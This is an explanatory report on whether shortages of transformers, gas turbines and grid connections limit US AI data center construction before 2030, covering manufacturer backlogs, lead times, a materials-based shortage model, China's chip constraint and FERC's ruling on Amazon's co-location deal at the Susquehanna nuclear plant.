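# Grid equipment shortages as a limit on AI data center construction

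## How a data center gets its power, and what would count as a limit

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models, and these chips need a great deal of electricity. In *Large Loads*, a report for the grid engineers' association ESIG, Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) expect most of the growth in electricity demand over the next five years to come from data centers and other big sites that each use 500 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

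Developers usually want that power sooner than turbine makers, transformer factories and grid operators can provide it. Some people think the equipment shortage caps how much AI computing companies can build before 2030, while others think it delays some sites and raises the cost of many. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which imports much of its grid equipment.

### From power plant to chip

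In a gas-fired power station, burning gas spins a heavy-duty turbine, which is far larger than the turbines and engines that some data centers run on their own land. The turbine turns a generator, which typically produces electricity at around 20,000 volts. That voltage is too low for sending power far, because the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. For a given amount of power, ten times the voltage means a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. A generator step-up transformer beside the generator therefore raises the output to transmission voltage. Hydroelectric dams need the same kind of transformer, as CleanTechnica's *US Hydropower Faces Supply Chain Challenges With Large Power Transformers* (2026) explains, so dam owners and gas plant developers buy from the same factories.

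The transmission line ends at a substation near the data center, where more transformers bring the voltage back down. The big units at both ends of the line are called large power transformers. They are custom-built, often weigh hundreds of tons, and change voltage between the transmission network and a power plant, substation or large customer. The switchgear around them consists of switches, circuit breakers and fuses that connect equipment and disconnect it when there is a fault.

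Meier and colleagues report that at a typical Google site, power travels around the building at 11,000 to 15,000 volts, and smaller transformers then reduce it to about 400 volts for the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Backup generators connect at the higher voltage. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) provide power until the generators start, though a site that only trains models can do without a UPS if it regularly saves its progress. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) describes the last few converters, in the racks and on the circuit boards, which bring the voltage down to about 1 volt at the chip.

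Each step loses some energy. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2–3% in the site's own distribution network, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack power supplies and 8–12% in the final regulators on the boards. Combined, these losses leave between 77% and 85% of the electricity for the chips, not counting the electricity used for cooling.

Most of the scarce equipment is high-voltage. Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* lists large power transformers, high-voltage switchgear and transmission cables, along with critical parts of gas turbines. The lead time for much of this equipment, from order to delivery, is now years. Manufacturers also report a backlog, which is the work they have contracted for but not yet delivered, measured in money or gigawatts.

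Projects have to wait for permission to connect to the grid as well as for hardware. A new power plant has to join a generator interconnection queue, the list of plants waiting to be studied and approved for connection. A data center has to file a large-load request, an application to draw power from the grid. Two important bodies here are PJM, which operates the largest US regional grid, covering all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales.

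Some developers try to skip part of the chain. Behind-the-meter generation is power produced on the customer's side of the utility meter, whether or not the site also has a grid connection. Co-location means placing the data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly. Bridging power is temporary on-site generation that runs until the grid connection is ready. These arrangements can avoid the need for a transmission line or a wait of a few years in a queue, but they still require generators, switchgear and usually transformers.

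### One gigawatt, counted in transformers

Suppose a campus draws 1 GW. Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), or gigavolt-amperes (GVA) for a thousand of those, because the total current heats the windings and some of that current does no useful work. The power factor is the ratio of useful power to the total the equipment has to carry. With a power factor of 0.95, the campus needs

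1,000 MW ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1,053 MVA.

If each transformer at the substation can handle 300 MVA, three can carry 900 MVA, which is not enough. The site needs four, or five if the owner wants a spare.

If one of the four transformers arrives a year late and each feeds its own group of buildings, a quarter of the campus (250 MW) goes without power for that year. If the operator can instead share the load among the other three, they can deliver 855 MW, which leaves a shortfall of 145 MW. An owner who refuses to run without a spare could count on only two of the three, which can deliver 570 MW.

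A delay to one machine would hold up a quarter of the campus, or 250 MW. That is enough power for roughly 900 to 1,200 current Nvidia racks, or 65,000 to 86,000 AI chips. This estimate uses figures from Mughees and colleagues, who say each 72-chip rack draws 190 to 230 kilowatts and assume that total site energy is 1.1 to 1.2 times what the computers use.

Smaller transformers would spread the risk, but the site would need more of them. If a new power plant supplies the campus, its step-up transformers must handle at least the same amount of power, so one gigawatt of new demand can require more than 2 GVA of large transformers. Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*, describes substations and finished transmission lines held up by transformers with no clear delivery date. He runs a steel fabricator that sells to the industry and wants more support for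 manufacturing, so he is not a neutral source, but the number of transformers needed makes his description plausible.

### Why factories expand slowly

Large power transformers are close to one-offs. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a US Department of Energy presentation, gives an average of about 1.3 units per design. Most orders therefore need new engineering work, and factories have few chances to get faster by repeating a design. Repeat orders can be faster. Power Magazine cites pre-pandemic lead times of 30 to 60 weeks, depending partly on whether the customer was reordering a proven design.

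Making transformers also takes skilled workers, who are hard to find. A transformer has copper windings around a steel core, and the ratio of turns between the windings sets the change in voltage. Workers have to wind and insulate those coils for very high voltages. Manufacturers told the energy research group RMI, for its study *Solving the Gridlock*, that labor shortages are among the biggest obstacles to expansion. Many of the plants are in rural areas, which makes hiring harder, according to a 2024 federal advisory report summarized in Global Transmission's *Focus on US grid reliability*.

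A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that the metal magnetizes easily in one direction and wastes less energy as heat. Only one US company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes it, at its Butler Works mill in Pennsylvania. Bazilian and Baker's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* mentions a second plant in Ohio. The company is investing $200 million at Butler, including $75 million from the Department of Energy. New furnaces there should be ready in 2029, according to Cleveland-Cliffs' *Steel Slab Electrified Induction Reheat Furnace Upgrade*, but they will replace existing ones, so it is unclear how much extra steel they will produce. The trade news service Yieh reports that the US military has arranged to buy up to 53,000 short tons from the same mill.

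The Butler mill limits how fast US transformer factories can grow using American steel, but the total supply reaching American buyers depends more on steel and factory space abroad. US factories met only 20% of the country's demand for large power transformers in 2025, by RMI's count, and imported transformers arrive with their cores already installed.

Even a finished transformer can take a long time to deliver. Bazilian and Baker write that large transformers often weigh 100 to 400 tons, and that some need one of only about ten suitable railcars in the country.

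Gas turbine production has its own bottlenecks. Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power) supply more than 75% of the gas projects under construction that RMI's *Gas Turbine Supply Constraints Threaten Grid Reliability* examined, and all three depend on specialist suppliers. The blades nearest the flame are precision castings in heat-resistant alloys, and the rotor that carries them starts as a huge forging. Experts at the Electric Power Research Institute told Power Magazine that these two parts are the current bottlenecks. Manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades, to be installed later on site, so that construction could continue. Four companies make most of the West's turbine blades and vanes, according to Business Report's *AI boom spins up demand for turbine makers*, and they also supply aircraft engine makers, which have long backlogs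 of their own.

All of these firms could invest more. Many hesitate because they remember what happened last time. After US electricity deregulation in the late 1990s, developers rushed to build gas plants, and annual turbine sales passed 60 GW, against a peak of 9 to 10 GW in the mid-1980s. Jaeger and Owen (2011), in *Footnote to History*, recall manufacturers rationing factory space and making customers sign reservation agreements with non-refundable deposits. (The industry still sells slot reservations, paid claims on a future place in a factory's schedule, made before a firm order.)

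Demand then fell sharply. Sansom and Schaal wrote at the time that developers had planned 380 GW of new plants in the United States, which had 750 GW, and dropped almost a quarter of the planned turbine capacity within six months of October 2001, when regulators announced an investigation of the energy trader Enron. Turbomachinery International's *Myth* (2025) gives the value of turbine production as an inflation-adjusted $32 billion at the peak and $8 billion in 2003. In it, the turbine engineers Klaus Brun and Rainer Kurz argue that new factories make sense only if the present boom lasts for many years.

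That caution looks reasonable for a turbine maker, because a factory that opens in 2029 has to find customers in the 2030s, and nobody can be sure that AI companies will still be ordering then. Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, estimates that the makers' expansion plans could raise annual production capacity by roughly 30% by 2030, a modest increase compared with the surge in orders.

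### Three claims that often get mixed up

People who say that equipment shortages are "limiting AI" may mean quite different things.

The claim that shortages delay particular projects is the easiest to support. Supporting it requires a site that was otherwise ready, a named piece of missing equipment, and some reason to think that permits, financing or late chips were not the real cause. Bazilian and Baker begin with the example of two new data centers in Silicon Valley that cannot start work because the equipment to supply them with electricity is unavailable. They name neither the sites nor the equipment, so the example is suggestive but not conclusive.

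**Shortages lower the total built by 2030.** Late projects alone do not prove this, because a campus that opens in 2029 instead of 2028 still counts in full at the end of 2030. Its chips may also go to another site that has power, in which case the country loses little computing during the delay. But if every project slips, the total does fall. If an industry were adding 10 GW a year, a general delay of six months would leave it 5 GW short on any given date.

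Determining whether equipment shortages limit AI data center construction requires evidence that covers the whole country and a comparison with what companies would have built if equipment had been plentiful. That means adding up expected deliveries of turbines and transformers, allowing for on-site power and other substitutes, and comparing the result with the chips and money available. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) examines a version of this question, focusing on how equipment problems affect the US grid's ability to meet AI demand by 2030.

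**Shortages of equipment, not of chips or money, set the pace of AI computing.** Economists would call equipment the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits the total, so that more of any other input would not raise it. Suppose a company has 300,000 chips but power for only 200,000. Extra transformers would be very valuable to it, while extra chips would sit unused. If it instead had power for 300,000 chips but could buy only 200,000, chips would be the constraint and more transformers would not help. Good evidence for this claim would be chips sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity, or chip makers with unsold stock while their customers wait for substations. Sold-out chip factories would be evidence against it.

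In *AI's Supply Chain Problem*, Gallino calls transformers, turbines and transmission lines the "binding constraint" on the AI buildout and "a hard ceiling on growth." His evidence is that the equipment takes years to get, and that data centers in PJM's territory should add five to seven GW of demand each year while only two to three GW of new generation comes online. These are good reasons to expect trouble in PJM, but they don't show whether chips and other inputs are plentiful. Gallino also expects the supply chain to catch up eventually, which doesn't quite fit with calling it a hard ceiling.

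### China, where the chips run short

In China, the binding constraint on AI data centers is chips rather than power. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that the country has been adding electricity supply on a scale that could help it narrow the AI gap with the United States. But US export controls restrict the chips Chinese companies can buy and make. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines the effect at one site.

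Researchers writing for Epoch AI, a research group, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They estimate that it has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity. The main Huawei chip at the campus has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times, so a Chinese operator needs more than three of the Huawei chips to match one B200 or B300.

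The satellite study cannot settle the matter alone, because Cottier and Bye worked out each building's power capacity from its cooling equipment and then assumed that Huawei had filled the racks. Their method would not reveal electricity going unused for lack of chips. A separate Epoch AI analysis of Huawei's production provides stronger evidence. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is very scarce in China. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as Chinese factories will supply it with in 2028, it would still produce only about a ninth as much as Nvidia.

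In that analysis, Huawei's main difficulty also starts to shift by 2028, from getting enough memory to making each chip good enough. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory shrinks from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. The main constraint in the United States could also shift before 2030, from chips to power or the reverse, depending on whether chip output or power supply grows faster.

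## Order books, delivery times and supply forecasts

How fast the American power supply can grow depends partly on how much equipment a few manufacturers ship each year. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, two of the three big turbine makers, publish quarterly results, so outsiders can follow their order books fairly closely. But the figures are worldwide and don't separate data centers from other customers.

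### Gas turbines

GE Vernova (2026) reported in July that its gas turbine backlog and slot reservations totaled 116 GW, up from 100 GW three months earlier. The total was 62 GW in September 2025 and 83 GW in December 2025, according to the company's year-end results.

Scott Strazik, the chief executive, describes the whole amount as equipment "under contract," but it includes slot reservations, which hold factory time for customers who can still decide not to buy.

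The wait depends on the rate of production. GE Vernova planned to reach 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate 116 GW of turbines would take 5.8 years. But it reportedly shipped only about 3 GW in the second quarter. At that pace, about 12 GW a year, the same turbines would take 9.7 years.

Neither number is a good forecast, because a single quarter can be unusually slow and because GE Vernova is expanding. It plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and is working toward 30 GW in 2030. The table uses these figures, with assumed values of 20 GW for 2027 and 27 GW for 2029 because the company gave no figures for those years.

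| Period | Turbines shipped (GW) | Left of the 116 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 | 106 |
| 2027 | 20 | 86 |
| 2028 | 24 | 62 |
| 2029 | 27 | 35 |
| 2030 | 30 | 5 |

On this schedule, the last of the 116 GW ships in early 2031. This is consistent with *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), which reported in July that the company was taking reservations for 2031 deliveries.

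A developer who orders a turbine from GE Vernova now will receive it too late to affect what gets built before 2030, and will still have to build a power plant around it. Other customers have already claimed most of the turbines the company can deliver in time. An AI company without a delivery slot would have to take over another customer's or find another supplier, perhaps of smaller turbines or engines.

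The wait may also get shorter if customers drop out. If GE Vernova's customers gave up a quarter of the 116 GW, roughly the share that US developers dropped after the last boom, the remaining 87 GW would ship by early 2030, about a year sooner.

There are some signs that demand is cooling. Strazik told investors in late October that turbine orders and reservations had slowed, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*. But the company now expects a total of at least 130 GW by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian-language news report. In July it had forecast 125 GW. Reaching 130 GW from 116 GW in two quarters would mean adding 7 GW a quarter, compared with an average of 18 GW over the previous three. Some of the difference is probably due to the factories shipping more.

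It is unclear whether the slowdown means AI developers need fewer turbines or dislike the terms. ServerNews also reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. A buyer facing that increase and a wait until 2031 might well look elsewhere. If demand is really weakening, prices should start to fall and earlier delivery dates open up.

*GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GE Vernova's total backlog was $197 billion in the third quarter. This figure is a poor guide to equipment shortages because it covers the whole company, including wind turbines and grid equipment. ServerNews divides it into $104 billion of equipment and $93 billion of services, so nearly half of it is for maintaining machines rather than building new ones.

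Siemens Energy has a shorter queue. Its turbine backlog was 69 GW at the end of June 2026 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The company shipped 6 GW in the previous three months, and at that rate the backlog would take 2.9 years to clear. Its executives quoted lead times of three years or more, so a turbine ordered in mid-2026 might arrive in the second half of 2029, leaving little time to install it before 2030. Siemens Energy booked 15 GW of new orders in the same three months. Each quarter like that adds more than four months to the wait, unless the company raises its output.

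Its total backlog, including services and grid equipment, rose from €136 billion at the end of June 2025 to €162 billion a year later, according to the trade site tEDmag. The fiscal year, which ended in September, was a record. Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reports that the profit margin before special items more than doubled, to 12.4%.

GE Vernova and Siemens Energy could both afford to expand faster. GE Vernova plans to raise its output by 50% between 2026 and 2030, which is quicker than the roughly 30% Luckow estimates for the industry. But it has also doubled its limit on share buybacks to $20 billion, and Siemens Energy has announced up to €9 billion of additional buybacks. This suggests they are holding back because they doubt the boom will last.

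The big three's caution has left room for competitors. Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US market. ServerNews reports that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US turbine orders. Counting only the big three's order books would therefore understate how many turbines American buyers can get.

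It is less clear how many of these turbines are for AI. GE Vernova has about 100 gas equipment customers in 25 countries, and ServerNews reports that 20% of them operate data centers. Their share of gigawatts could be different, and a utility that buys a turbine to supply a data center presumably counts as a utility. Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy’s gas turbine boom brives highest-ever order backlog of €136bn*, from August 2025, seems to attribute about 60% of that company's 14 GW of turbine orders in the fiscal year to date, or more than 8 GW, to US data center operators. The wording is ambiguous, however, and the 60% may refer to the United States as a whole.

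### Transformers

A survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that lead times in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers. Before the pandemic, lead times were 30 to 60 weeks, according to Power Magazine.

*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) cites a lower figure, with transformer lead times of up to two years, four times as long as before 2022. This figure is for transformers in general, which may explain part of the difference.

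If Wood Mackenzie's averages still hold, a large transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive around May 2029, and a step-up transformer around September 2029. A developer who orders transformers now could still have them before 2030, unlike a new customer for a GE Vernova turbine. Some orders will take longer than the average, and a site that relies on a new gas plant needs both turbines and transformers.

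Long lead times don't necessarily reduce the number of transformers that get installed. If every customer knows the wait is 128 weeks and orders 128 weeks ahead, the factories deliver just as many each year as they would with a shorter line. The total falls when factories make fewer transformers a year than customers need, and then the line keeps growing. (A long but steady wait still hurts companies that change their plans often, as AI companies do.)

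GE Vernova's Electrification business, which sells transformers and switchgear, had an equipment backlog of $42.2 billion at the end of the third quarter of 2026 and quarterly revenue of $3.9 billion, according to Phillips. Dividing the backlog by annual revenue at that rate gives a rough estimate of 2.7 years to fill the orders, close to the lead times in Wood Mackenzie's survey.

The backlog had grown 60% in a year and revenue 51%, so the same calculation a year earlier would have given about 2.6 years. The business seems to have been almost keeping up with its orders despite the long backlog, but this is only suggestive because higher prices and GE Vernova's purchase of the transformer maker Prolec GE affect the figures.

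GE Vernova says data centers ordered more than $5 billion of equipment from its Electrification business in the first half of 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

Manufacturers are adding capacity. Penrod reports that Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production by 50% by 2030. GE Vernova has agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes high-voltage grid equipment, for $9 billion, but the deal will not close until late 2027 and at first will transfer ownership of existing factories without adding capacity.

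American buyers, who depend on imports, also have to compete for foreign output. Yao and Dvorkin cite European plans to install 429 transformers by 2030.

New transformer designs may eventually ease the shortage. ServerNews reports that one large cloud company has ordered a 6 MW solid-state transformer from GE Vernova. These devices use power electronics for much of what a heavy core and windings do in a conventional transformer. A campus that draws 1 GW would need about 170 6 MW units, so they are more likely to replace the smaller transformers near the buildings than the large ones at the substation.

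### Estimating the shortage from copper and steel

Yao and Dvorkin, engineers at Johns Hopkins University, used a model to try to estimate how much equipment the country will lack in 2030, which order books cannot show. The model covers transformers of all sizes, uninterruptible power supplies, and the electronics that connect solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and car chargers to the grid.

The model starts with forecasts of power plants and electricity demand and calculates how much equipment these would require. It then adds replacements for old equipment, using curves that give the chance that a machine has failed by a certain age. One version assumes normal lifespans, and another assumes that harsh conditions shorten them.

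An ordinary transformer contains about 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per GVA of capacity. The smaller transformers at data centers contain less steel, about 446 tons per GVA, but much more copper, about 280 tons per GVA.

Yao and Dvorkin estimate the supply of materials used in grid equipment from tables that record what each industry buys and which regions it buys from. They then calculate how much of the required equipment manufacturers could make with the available materials, and count the rest as the shortage.

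If electricity demand grows quickly, the United States would have 270 to 274 GVA less equipment than it needs by 2030, a shortfall of about 28.5%. That implies it would need roughly 950 GVA in total, of which manufacturers would supply about 680. Copper would become the limit in 2027, and steel and nickel would run short later. Trade disruption would worsen the shortage. Letting transformers carry more power when conditions keep them cool would ease it somewhat.

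A single gigawatt of demand can be counted four times in the 270 GVA shortage, because power from a new gas plant may pass through two large transformers, a smaller one and a UPS. The total also includes equipment for solar farms, car chargers and the replacement of old equipment, much of which has nothing to do with AI. The shortage therefore does not mean that 270 GW of data centers would go without power.

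The copper limit is implausible as a physical shortage. The 1 GW campus discussed earlier needs about 1.05 GVA of equipment at each stage. By Yao and Dvorkin's figures, its substation transformers would contain about 70 tons of copper, its smaller transformers 295 tons and its UPS equipment 74 tons, or roughly 440 tons in all. At an illustrative price of $10,000 a ton, that copper would cost $4.4 million, while the campus costs tens of billions. Even if the price tripled, copper would be a negligible share of the total cost.

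If all 950 GVA used copper at the high rate of data center transformers, the country would need about 266,000 tons by 2030, less than the 324,000 tons that Europe's grid expansion could require in 2030 alone, according to an estimate Yao and Dvorkin cite. The limit in their model therefore seems to come from how much copper the tables assign to this industry rather than from how much exists. Transformer makers could outbid many other users of copper, because copper is a small part of the value of what they sell.

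But the model could also be too optimistic. Yao and Dvorkin use materials as a stand-in for manufacturing capacity because companies keep most data on their factories private. A country with plenty of copper can still lack the workers to wind coils or the space to build and test equipment. The model also mainly traces materials used in US manufacturing, although most large power transformers are imported with the copper already inside. These problems push the estimate in different directions, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 28.5%.

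The effect on AI depends mostly on how manufacturers divide the available equipment among customers. Suppose data centers needed 150 of the 950 GVA. If every customer received the same share of its order, data centers would be short about 43 GVA. They would get everything they needed if manufacturers served them first, but nothing if manufacturers served them last, because the national shortage is larger than 150 GVA.

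Data centers would probably end up near the front of the queue for equipment, because an AI company would lose far more by leaving a building full of chips idle for a year than by paying a few million dollars extra for a transformer. Other customers would then bear much of the shortage. RAND warns that more than half of North America faces a substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years, as data centers, industry and electrification all increase demand.

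An AI company can outbid a solar developer for a transformer, but its data center may still have nothing to connect to if the local utility is waiting for equipment for its own substation.

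## Grid connection queues and FERC's Amazon-Talen decision

A utility can't order the right equipment for a data center until its engineers know what the site needs, and working that out can take years. Some of the wait for a grid connection therefore comes from engineering work rather than equipment manufacturing. Power plants and data centers go through separate connection procedures, and equipment shortages affect them at different points.

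### Two waiting lists

The developer of a new power plant joins the generator interconnection queue by applying to the grid operator, which carries out a series of impact studies. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains that these studies establish what new equipment the grid needs before the plant can connect, and who pays for it. The developer then signs an interconnection agreement, and construction can begin.

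In 2025 the median time from application to connection agreement was well over three years, and the time from application to operation was more than five, according to Berkeley Lab figures that the American Public Power Association published in July 2026. More than half of the wait therefore seems to come before the agreement. Engineering studies and paperwork take up most of that time, and the grid operator may have to repeat both if other projects drop out and leave their share of the upgrade costs unpaid.

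Equipment shortages cause more of the delay after the connection agreement than before it. If a developer waits three years for an agreement and only then orders a transformer with a lead time of 128 weeks, the transformer arrives about five and a half years after the application. Had the developer ordered it when applying, it would have been ready before the agreement. But ordering early means paying for a custom-built transformer for a plant that may never get permission to connect. Grid upgrades are harder to start early because the connection studies have to identify them first.

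A data center files a large-load request, usually with its local utility. The steps are similar to those for connecting a power plant. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra demand, decides what to upgrade and who pays, signs an agreement and builds the upgrades. FERC has required standard procedures for connecting large power plants since 2003, but the rules for customers vary by utility and state. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, reports that large customers of Commonwealth Edison in Illinois paid 8.2% of their connection costs and other customers paid the rest. In Ohio, American Electric Power (AEP) stopped accepting data center requests, then reached a settlement that calls for collateral and a minimum charge from sites above 25 MW.

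Some utilities report that large customers wait as long as 7 to 10 years for a grid connection, and Norris and colleagues say equipment shortages are lengthening these waits. Lead times for high-voltage circuit breakers had reached 151 weeks by late 2023, and a federal power agency in the West reported lead times of up to five and a half years for the higher voltages. A site that needs such a breaker would wait years even if the utility approved its request immediately.

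*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the binding constraint on American computing. It says the biggest cloud companies can't get enough power to run the chips they already have, but gives no figures for the idle chips. It also reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. Developers have responded by building elsewhere, so a long wait in Virginia can move a project without lowering total U.S. capacity. CSIS cites projections that capacity will more than double in 29 states.

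### Why the totals are misleading

At the end of 2025, the generator queue held 2,061 GW of power plants and storage, more than one and a half times the combined capacity of all the country's existing power plants. The total had fallen 10% in a year and was about a fifth below its peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. Interconnection.fyi, which compiles the data with Berkeley Lab, has since counted 1,980 GW.

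Most of these plants will probably never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, 75% had been withdrawn, and 12% was still pending. More than 40% of projects drop out even after signing a connection agreement. If the current queue has a similar completion rate, developers will eventually build between 13% and 25% of it, or roughly 270 to 515 GW. Much of that would be solar farms and batteries, which can't run at full output around the clock.

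A shrinking queue can therefore be a good sign. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of projects in 2025, after FERC and several grid operators reformed their procedures. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, describes a shift from unchecked queue growth to filtering projects.

Gas capacity in the queue, in contrast, rose 86% in a year to 253 GW at the end of 2025, and Interconnection.fyi's later count is 414 GW. GE Vernova plans to make about 20 GW of turbines a year, and Siemens Energy has been shipping about 24 GW a year. At those rates, the two companies would need more than nine years to supply 414 GW, even if they sold only in the United States. Turbines therefore look like a tighter limit on gas plants than the queue, and faster interconnection studies would mainly help developers who have already reserved turbines.

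Large-load requests are inflated too. A company that wants one 500 MW campus may ask four utilities for power, adding 2 GW to the total. Other requests come from speculators who have land but no tenant. The American Public Power Association reports that Wood Mackenzie counts about 600 GW of US data center projects that still need power, against 183 GW with signed construction or supply agreements with utilities. The 183 GW equals about 22% of US peak demand in 2025, according to T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026). By the same measure, the other 600 GW would be more than 70%.

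Even 183 GW is far more than Wood Mackenzie expects developers to build by 2030. It forecasts that US data center capacity will grow by 86 GW, from about 24 GW in 2026 to 110 GW in 2030. In a scenario where long lead times and connection queues persist, capacity still reaches about 95 GW.

A signed agreement doesn't guarantee electricity either. T&D World reports that 58% of the committed demand is with utilities that own wires but aren't responsible for securing generation. In PJM, commitments to large customers are three times the dependable capacity that Wood Mackenzie expects from the generator queue.

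### Amazon's nuclear shortcut

A data center can avoid much of this by connecting directly to a power plant that is already running. Amazon tried this at Susquehanna, a 2,520 MW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania majority-owned by Talen Energy. In 2024 Talen announced a $650 million agreement with Amazon Web Services. PJM's agreement with the plant already allowed 300 MW of co-located load, and in June 2024 PJM asked FERC to approve an increase to 480 MW.

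PJM had found that the plant could supply 480 MW to the data center without grid upgrades, according to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024). Susquehanna eventually wanted to supply 960 MW, and anything above 480 MW would have required upgrades. The 180 MW in dispute, however, required neither a new power plant nor new transmission equipment.

The obstacle was the legal test for departing from the standard interconnection agreement, which grid operators normally have to use. An operator that wants different terms bears a "high burden" to show that they are necessary because of specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues or other unique factors, even if they are as good as the standard terms or better.

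PJM argued that Susquehanna met the test because the arrangement was the first of its kind. FERC disagreed on November 1, 2024. Many of the proposed terms matched PJM's general guidance on co-location, and other companies wanted similar arrangements, so PJM hadn't shown that Susquehanna needed special treatment. (The more popular co-location became, the harder it was to defend as an exception.)

AEP and Exelon, another utility, had objected that the data center would rely on the grid without paying for it. They argued that a nuclear plant needs outside power to operate and that other plants would have to adjust their output as the data center's demand changed. They also cited a November 2023 outage at one of the two reactors. Susquehanna admitted that the data center had drawn grid power for several hours, but said it had paid for the service and installed equipment to prevent a repeat.

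AEP and Exelon estimated that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year onto other customers, based on what a 480 MW customer would pay under the rates of the local utility, PPL. Susquehanna replied that PPL would miss out on this revenue but other customers would not have to cover it, because PPL had built nothing to serve the data center. PPL also thought the estimate was too high.

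Susquehanna's argument about the $140 million figure is stronger. But a customer that benefits from a shared grid can reasonably owe something toward it, even if nobody builds anything new for that customer. The $140 million works out to about $34 per megawatt-hour, which would add noticeably to a power bill but seems unlikely to stop a company from building a multibillion-dollar campus.

FERC voted 2–1 to reject the agreement, with two commissioners not taking part. Chairman Willie Phillips dissented, calling the decision "a step backward" for reliability and national security. He would have accepted the agreement and required regular reports on it. Mark Christie, who voted with the majority, stressed that FERC was rejecting the filing "without prejudice" and that the arrangement might be acceptable with better evidence. The decision did not ban co-location, and the existing 300 MW limit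 stayed in place.

The 180 MW could have powered roughly 47,000 to 62,000 current AI chips, so rules alone can delay a meaningful amount of computing. But power that a reactor sends to a data center is no longer available to other customers, and AEP and Exelon warned that replacement plants would take years to develop. Those plants would need turbines and transformers, so co-location at an existing plant lets one buyer avoid the equipment shortage while making it worse for everyone else. Susquehanna's experts answered that a data center drawing the same power from the grid would have the same effect on the market. That is a fair point, but it means that co-location doesn't solve the shortage of generation.

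### From one contract to new rules

FERC confirmed its decision in April 2025. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Again Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2025), the commission also clarified that other companies could still file non-standard agreements for co-located data centers. Susquehanna challenged FERC in a federal appeals court.

In June 2025, before the court ruled, Talen and Amazon announced a new contract for up to 1,920 MW through 2042, four times the limit that FERC had rejected. Under this contract, PPL delivers the power over the grid, so Amazon pays transmission charges like other customers. FERC's decision seems to have changed how Amazon gets the electricity and what it pays for delivery, without reducing the amount it wants to buy.

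In December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules on co-location inadequate and ordered PJM to write clearer ones. FERC also required PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service, including options for customers that agree to limit how much power they draw from the grid or to accept interruptions. Developers would then have less need to argue for an exception each time.

The Energy Department wanted national rules, and on October 23, 2025, it asked FERC to ensure "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). FERC has not adopted a national rule. Instead, on June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their current rules or propose changes. It told them to address study procedures, cost shifting, co-location and services for flexible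 customers, among other things.

Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that this fell short of what the Trump administration wanted. The rulemaking remains open, and FERC has not ruled out nationwide action, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The June orders don't apply to the main Texas grid operator, ERCOT, although Texas has more planned data center capacity than any other state.

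States' authority over electricity customers limits what FERC can approve. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to sometimes cut power to large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. It said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

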